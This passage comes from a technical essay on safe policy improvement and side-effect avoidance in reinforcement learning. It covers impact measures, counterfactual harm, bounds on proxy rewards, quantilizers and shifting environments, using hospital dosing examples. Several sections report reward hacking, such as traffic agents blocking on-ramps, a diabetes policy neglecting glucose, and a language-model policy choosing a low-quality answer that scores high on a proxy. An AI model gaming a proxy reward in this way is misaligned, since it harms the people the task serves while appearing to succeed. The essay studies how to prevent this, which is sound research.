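If n′ is 5, ending up 3 steps from the goal adds nothing to the bonus, while ending up 8 steps away reduces it from γ⁵ to γ⁸. If the customer eats the sushi under the default policy, tasks that involve the sushi give no bonus whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to save it. Since max(n, n′) is never less than n′, no policy can get a larger bonus than the default policy. This proves that the bonus gives the agent no reason to interfere in a deterministic environment.

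In the experiments, an exact version of the method left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in any task where the researchers could compute it. Without the default policy, it took the sushi in every episode. A neural-network version was less reliable. With the default policy, it interfered 0.05 times per episode instead of 0.64, but it still pushed the box into the corner in about a fifth of episodes. In a puzzle with three boxes, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

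Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The 2020 paper's authors want to compare what the agent does with what would have happened on that occasion, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities, partly because tiny disturbances can make any two futures differ. But a robot that kept the person out and broke the vase itself 10% of the time would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged.

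*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an agent that learns its true goal only later and so has to keep many possible goals within reach. It proves that the best policy maximises expected reward minus a penalty for lost ability to achieve those goals, compared with a default policy followed from the start. The choice of default policy doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the penalty is a simple difference in which gains offset losses, and the reference term is the same whatever the agent does. The default policy matters in other impact measures because they ignore or penalise gains. Crediting gains in full would remove the need to choose a default policy, but the agent would again have a reason to take the sushi.

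### Can a reference state be neutral?

Impact measures are meant to let a designer prevent damage without describing everything people value. Lindner and colleagues argue that the choice of reference state undermines this aim. They say the reference should come from a safe policy, and which policies are safe depends on the task. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but not for a car. The designer must also know the task's purpose to tell which effects the agent may undo.

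Their argument about human values mainly concerns the deviation measure. In their example, a system runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that is switched off. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. A better reference state wouldn't help, because the measure has to reflect that toxic waste is worse than oxygen.

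Krakovna and colleagues give the best reply in their 2020 paper, where they write that the default policy represents "what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action". It is meant to exclude outcomes that the agent didn't cause, even if they are bad. If the wind would have broken a vase anyway, a cleaning robot shouldn't be penalized for it. On this view, the choice of reference state is a matter of fact, not values.

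The reply works for the cleaning robot but not for a car whose default is to leave the wheel alone. Without the system, a human would have driven the car around the bend, so the crash isn't what would have happened anyway. The reply therefore supports comparing with a world without the system, not with a null action. The designer has to work out what that world would look like separately for every task, though the question may be a factual one. The 2020 paper takes the default policy as given and leaves the choice to future work. Lindner and colleagues are therefore right that the reference state depends on the task, but their point about values applies mostly to the measure.

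### Default actions in definitions of harm

Attempts to define harm face the same choice. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm of an action by comparing a person's actual outcome with the outcome they would have had under a default action. The harm is the expected value of

max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome)),

where U is how good the outcome is for that person. Like relative reachability, this formula counts only losses.

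Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but treatment 2 kills some who would have recovered untreated. The table gives the share of patients who die but would have survived under the default, assuming that a patient's responses to the two treatments are independent of each other and of how the disease would develop untreated.

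| What the doctor does | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% |

The default always has a harm of zero, so if guidelines recommend treatment 2 and a patient dies of an allergic reaction to it, using the guidelines as the default hides the harm. Richens and colleagues would instead use no treatment as the default. They use the guidelines as the default for a doctor who neglects to give the recommended treatment, and doing nothing as the default for a passing stranger with no duty to help. They say no single default suits every situation, and they offer no general method for choosing one.

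*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In one example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely, so compared with inaction, the car helped him. Bob says the car harmed him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle if alerted.

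In simple cases, their definition counts an action as harmful if it leaves someone below the default level and another available action would have left them better off. People can disagree about the right level, which Beckers and colleagues consider an advantage because it shows what a dispute is about. Richens and colleagues object that the full definition can blame people who couldn't have changed the outcome. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom enemy snipers would have shot either way.

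*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids a fixed default by defining harm for any two actions where one is better on average. The harm rate is the share of people who do worse under that action than under the other. For example, Treatment 2 is better on average than no treatment but has a harm rate of 10%. Someone still has to choose which two actions to compare.

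## What a certificate of improvement leaves out

A hospital can choose a sensible baseline, collect enough records, run a valid test and still end up with worse treatment. The reward may measure the wrong thing, or the average may improve while some patients do much worse. If the test permits a small loss at each update, those losses can add up over many updates. The patient population may also change after the records end.

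### A gain on the wrong reward

All the tests described so far compare policies by the reward the designer wrote down. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy on a diabetes simulator with a reward that put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The policy scored well but left glucose far outside the healthy range. With enough data, HCPI would have certified it as an improvement.

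Laidlaw and colleagues call the written reward a *proxy* if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the baseline visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy performs worse on the true reward than the baseline does. The correlation requirement rules out rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. An earlier definition of unhackable proxies was much too strict, because it allowed only rescaled copies of the true reward.

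In one traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers, and the true goal is short journeys. Average speed is a good proxy under normal driving because faster traffic shortens journeys. But the cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway and left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a strong correlation can fail. In it, a language model gives one of three answers to a prompt.

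| Answer | Probability under the baseline | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between quality and score is 0.88, because answer A has higher quality and a higher score than answer B, and answer C is rare. A policy that maximises the score always gives answer C, which lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.4.

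### How much true gain a proxy gain guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain. Let P be the proxy gain over the baseline and T the true gain, each in standard deviations of that reward under the baseline. Let μ_b(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the baseline spends taking action a in state s, and μ(s,a) the same share for the new policy. The distance between the two is

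χ² = Σ (μ − μ_b)² / μ_b,

and the bound is

T ≥ ( P − √((1 − r²)χ²) ) / r.

To derive it, rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, and call them Z̃ (proxy) and Z (true). The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is Z̃ − rZ. Its variance under the baseline is 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r². Switching to the new policy changes its mean by P − rT. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no such change can exceed the square root of the variance times χ², so

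P − rT ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²).

Solving for T gives the bound.

With r = 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed true gain is (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or 0.33. A policy with a larger proxy gain of 1.5 but χ² = 4 gets (1.5 − 1.6)/0.6 = −0.17, so the bound doesn't rule out a loss. The first policy has the largest proxy gain possible at its distance from the baseline, because the same inequality applied to the proxy alone shows that P cannot exceed √χ². At r = 0.6, the bound certifies an improvement only when the proxy gain is more than 80% of this maximum. At r = 0.9, the proxy gain must be more than 44% of it.

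Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter version by finding the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy:

T ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

For r = 0.6, P = 1 and χ² = 1, the new bound gives 0.6 instead of 0.33. Both bounds reach zero at the same proxy gain, so the new one certifies larger gains but no additional policies. The two bounds give the following results for the three answers.

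| New policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain, first bound | Guaranteed true gain, tighter bound | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Always C | 1.25 | 49 | −2.39 | −2.19 | −2.19 |

Using either bound requires knowing r. A hospital could estimate it by asking specialists to judge a sample of its past treatment and comparing their judgements with the proxy, but small errors in the estimate matter. With P = 0.85 and χ² = 1, the first bound certifies a gain of 0.08 if r is 0.6 and none if r is 0.5. The new policy must also never do anything that the baseline never does, since χ² would then be infinite. Even when a better policy exists, the bound may not certify it. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks where some policy beats the baseline on both rewards, but the bound is not above zero for any policy.

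### Staying close to what the baseline visits

The bound suggests training a policy on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Developers of language models already use a similar penalty when they train on a reward learned from human preferences. That penalty limits the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for its next action have changed.

Over many steps, similar action probabilities can lead to very different states. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the baseline every hour looks almost identical to it at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts further and further from its level under the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences between the states and actions the two policies visit, which they estimate with a neural network. The χ² divergence also penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence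 does.

They tested five tasks with five training runs each. The table shows the median true reward at the best penalty weight.

| Task | Baseline | Proxy alone | KL penalty on action probabilities | χ² penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
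| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the baseline every time. The usual penalty prevented most of the damage but hardly improved on the baseline in the pandemic task and fell slightly short of it in the glucose task, while the χ² penalty recovered most of the possible gain in glucose control. (For the language model, each answer counts as a single action, so penalising visits and penalising action probabilities amount to the same thing.)

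These results are somewhat better than a designer could expect, because the researchers chose the penalty weight using the true reward, which a designer would not know. Liu and colleagues make this objection and add that the original network was trained too little to estimate the divergence well, so policies still visited states and actions that the baseline never visits, where the proxy could be arbitrarily wrong. Training the network for longer reduced such visits. Their own method, which optimises for the worst true reward consistent with r, had better worst-case performance. But it still needs a value for r, and halving their theoretical bound on the estimation error takes 16 times as many samples.

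Best-of-N sampling is also vulnerable to reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of answers that the reward model is uncertain about.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the damage without knowing r. A *quantilizer* ranks actions by the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring ones until they make up a share q of the baseline's probability. It then picks among them at random, in proportion to how often the baseline takes each. A 0.1-quantilizer imitates the tenth of clinicians' choices that score highest on the proxy. With q = 1 it copies the baseline, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser restricted to actions the baseline sometimes takes.

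A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline. If every action has a hidden cost of zero or more, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most ten times the baseline's.

The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how often the baseline causes harm. If one in a thousand of the clinicians' decisions causes severe harm, a 0.1-quantilizer causes it in at most 1% of decisions. If one in ten does, the bound is 100%, which offers no protection. The worst case occurs when the harmful actions all rank near the top under the proxy, for example because it rewards a rapid fall in glucose and the riskiest doses achieve that.

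The bound also doesn't show that a quantilizer improves on the baseline. If the baseline's expected hidden cost is 0.05, a 0.1-quantilizer's can reach 0.5, so the proxy reward must rise by more than 0.45 to guarantee a better true result. Certifying an improvement with the correlation bound is also hard. A 0.1-quantilizer has a χ² of 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. For a single decision with normally distributed proxy scores, its proxy gain is about 1.75 standard deviations, so certifying any true gain requires a correlation above 0.81.

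*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee depends on a limit to how beneficial hidden effects can be. Suppose half of the baseline's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden harm of 100. The baseline's average hidden effect is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer may choose only from the harmful half. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the baseline has any guarantee.

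Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and with ordinary reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations. In one task, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the ordinary learner leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers earned more true reward than ordinary learning on all three tasks. Only the 0.01-quantilizer on the hopping task did substantially better than imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theorem applied.

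MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately at each of three decisions can make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely as the baseline does. Ranking whole policies instead of single decisions limits the increase to a factor of ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for tasks with many decisions, assuming that costs are independent.

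### Small losses that add up

A hospital that updates its dosing policy every few months may make each new policy the next baseline. Suppose each update meets the SPI condition with ζ = 0.02. After 20 updates, performance could be up to 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 below that of the original policy. If the original sliding scale performed at −1.0, the hospital could end up at −1.4 even though every update met the condition.

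The error probabilities add up too, as they do when a hospital tests many candidates. With δ = 0.01 for each update, the chance that at least one of the 20 certificates is wrong can be as high as 20%.

The limits on reward hacking also loosen when each improved policy becomes the next baseline. A 0.5-quantilizer built on another 0.5-quantilizer picks from the top half of the top half, so it is a 0.25-quantilizer of the original baseline. After five rounds with the same proxy, it picks from the top 1/32, and the expected hidden cost can be 32 times that of the original baseline, compared with twice after one round. A designer who relies on the correlation bound must remeasure r under each new baseline, because the proxy may be less accurate in the states that the updated policy visits.

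Comparing every candidate with the original baseline stops the losses from accumulating. If each candidate can be at most 0.02 worse than the sliding scale, the policy in use after 20 updates is at −1.02 or better, provided its own certificate is correct. However, the hospital could lose improvements it has already made. If earlier updates had raised performance to −0.6, a candidate at −1.0 would still pass.

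The hospital can require each candidate to pass against both the original and the current policy, splitting δ between the two tests. But evidence about the original becomes harder to get once nobody uses it. New records come from later policies, and the importance weights become extreme as those policies move away from the sliding scale. Old records still show how the sliding scale performed, but only under the conditions of that time.

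Another option is to keep the total permitted loss within ζ by allowing ζ/2 for the first update, ζ/4 for the second and so on. Under the SPIBB formula, however, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of records required, so the fifth update would need 256 times as many as the first. If ζ is zero, no permitted loss accumulates, but for every update the hospital must find a candidate with a gain large enough to detect.

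### Averages that hide losses

Suppose a new policy improves the return by 1 for 90% of patients and lowers it by 5 for the other 10%. The average gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. With enough records, the policy passes any test of average performance, and more data only makes the hospital more confident in that average gain.

The multi-objective method of Satija and colleagues offers a partial remedy. With one performance measure ρ_k for each objective k, it requires

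Pr( ρ_k(π) ≥ ρ_k(π_b) − ζ for every k ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user still chooses weights for the objectives, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum among policies that meet the condition. Badly chosen weights can therefore lead it to miss an opportunity, but not to accept a large loss on one objective for a gain on another.

Their main algorithm is Soft-SPIBB with an added constraint that the new policy must be advantageous, in Scholl and colleagues' sense, on every objective. A second version follows HCPI, with a lower bound for each objective and a Bonferroni correction for testing several objectives at once.

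On 100 random grids with a goal and pits to avoid, learners that maximised only the weighted sum often did worse than the baseline on one of the two objectives, however large the dataset. Both new algorithms kept the failure rate below the permitted 10%.

Satija and colleagues also used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective gave 100 for survival and −100 for death, and the other gave a penalty for treatments that clinicians had given fewer than ten times in similar cases. The table shows estimates from held-out records.

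| Policy | Survival return (higher is better) | Penalty for rare treatments (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum, survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Soft-SPIBB version, survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Soft-SPIBB version, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The 97.7 would mean that at least 98.8% of patients survived, which is hard to believe for severe sepsis and probably reflects poor estimates for rare treatments. In 722 of the 750 types of patient state, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A standard learner that maximised survival alone recommended them in 562 of these 722, while the constrained policy with equal weights recommended them in 93. With equal weights, though, even the unconstrained learner met both conditions. Satija and colleagues describe such weights as rare.

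Their theorem is stronger than a guarantee about the average patient because it holds from every state. If the records distinguish the 10% who would lose 5, the theorem limits their loss too. But the limit is the same as for the repaired Soft-SPIBB, ε · V_max/(1 − γ), where V_max is the largest possible return. On the grids, γ was 0.99 and the smallest fixed budget was 0.01, so the theorem allowed a loss of V_max, half the range of possible returns. At the next budget, 0.1, it allowed a loss of ten times V_max, which is more than any policy can lose. The low failure rates are therefore experimental evidence and do not follow from the theorem.

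A hospital could also make each group of patients a separate objective. If it can recognise the 10% who do worse under the new policy before treating them, it should leave their treatment unchanged and give the new policy to everybody else, which raises the average gain from 0.4 to 0.9. If nothing in the records distinguishes them, no policy can treat them differently, and the hospital can't give them a separate objective. Small groups are also harder to test. The standard error for a group with a tenth of the patients is about 3.2 times that for the whole population, if returns vary equally in both. A group's average can also hide losses for some of its members.

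*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a company that sends its users text messages to raise retention. The cost of the messages is a *guardrail*, an outcome that must not get much worse than under the current policy. SNPL adds random noise when it narrows down the candidate policies, so that no single record has much influence on the choice. It can then test the remaining policies on the same data with a modest correction, instead of splitting the data or correcting for every candidate. In an experiment that compared 2,949 candidate policies and allowed the cost to rise by up to 50%, it found acceptable improvements up to four times as often as existing approaches. The guarantee covers only the goal and the chosen guardrails, so someone has to think of each possible harm in advance.

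### When conditions change after the records end

An SPI certificate is a claim about the environment that produced the records. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, the candidate policy is better than the baseline on average over five years but gets steadily worse, perhaps because the hospital operates on older patients each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Average | Year 6, if the trend continues |
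|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Sliding scale | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

A test that pools the five years of records finds a gain of 0.1. In the sixth year, when the hospital would use the policy, it would produce a loss of 0.2. More records from the same five years would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong conclusion.

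One response is to limit how fast the environment can change. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, prove that if the transition probabilities for any action change by at most ε_P in total between episodes, and expected rewards by at most ε_R, then a policy's performance changes by at most

γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

per episode, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and constant rewards, performance could change by 9.9 from one patient to the next. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so after about 20 patients the bound allows any change at all. Chandak and colleagues give an example where the bound holds exactly, so a better proof would not help.

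They assume instead that performance itself follows a smooth trend, and forecast it. Their method, SPIN, works as follows:

1. For each past episode, use importance weighting to estimate the return that the candidate would have achieved. Do the same for the current policy.
2. Fit a curve to each series of estimates, for example a sum of sine and cosine waves.
3. Extend both curves to the future episode of interest.
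4. Flip the signs of the fitting errors at random many times and refit, to find out how much the forecasts could vary by chance.
5. Adopt the candidate only if the lower bound of its forecast is above the upper bound of the current policy's forecast.

After SPIN adopts an update, the new policy becomes the baseline and SPIN collects more data. Step 5 is the strict comparison that Petrik and colleagues criticised, so SPIN can reject good candidates that might pass a test based on a forecast of the difference between the two policies.

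Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests change with the seasons. The comparison method uses the same kind of safety test but assumes that nothing changes. The permitted rate of harmful updates was 5%.

| Speed of change | Gain, SPIN | Harmful updates, SPIN | Gain, no change assumed | Harmful updates, no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.0% |
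| 1 | 0.28 | 4.7% | 0.12 | 19.8% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 6.4% | 0.07 | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 6.6% | 0.07 | 11.9% |

The ordinary test was most dangerous when change was slow. Fast changes make past returns vary more, so the test's estimates become uncertain and it keeps the current policy. Slow changes create less uncertainty, so the test is more likely to approve a new policy. SPIN slightly exceeded the 5% limit at the two higher speeds. Its guarantee is only asymptotic, and it reuses test data from earlier rounds, which makes successive tests dependent. A version that forecast performance but skipped the safety test made harmful updates about 40% of the time. SPIN also stayed close to the limit on a diabetes simulator where patients' sensitivity to insulin varied, although performance there didn't follow the assumed kind of trend exactly.

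The method cannot handle sudden breaks in a trend. If the hospital switches to a faster-acting insulin, the old trend no longer predicts what comes next. SPIN also assumes that the system's own past actions don't cause the change. This can be false for a recommender system that shapes its users' tastes, or for a hospital where nurses check glucose less often once they trust the software.

Recent SPI methods still assume a fixed environment. Galesloot and colleagues define the problem as improving on the baseline in one true MDP, and SNPL assumes that all observations come from the same distribution.

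A hospital can check for such changes by keeping some patients on the old policy. Suppose it treats 2,000 patients a year and randomly assigns a tenth of them to the sliding scale and the rest to the new policy. If returns have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference in mean returns after a year is about 0.075, so the hospital would probably notice a loss of 0.2. This comparison requires no forecast and also works after a sudden break, but patients have to experience the loss before the hospital can detect it.
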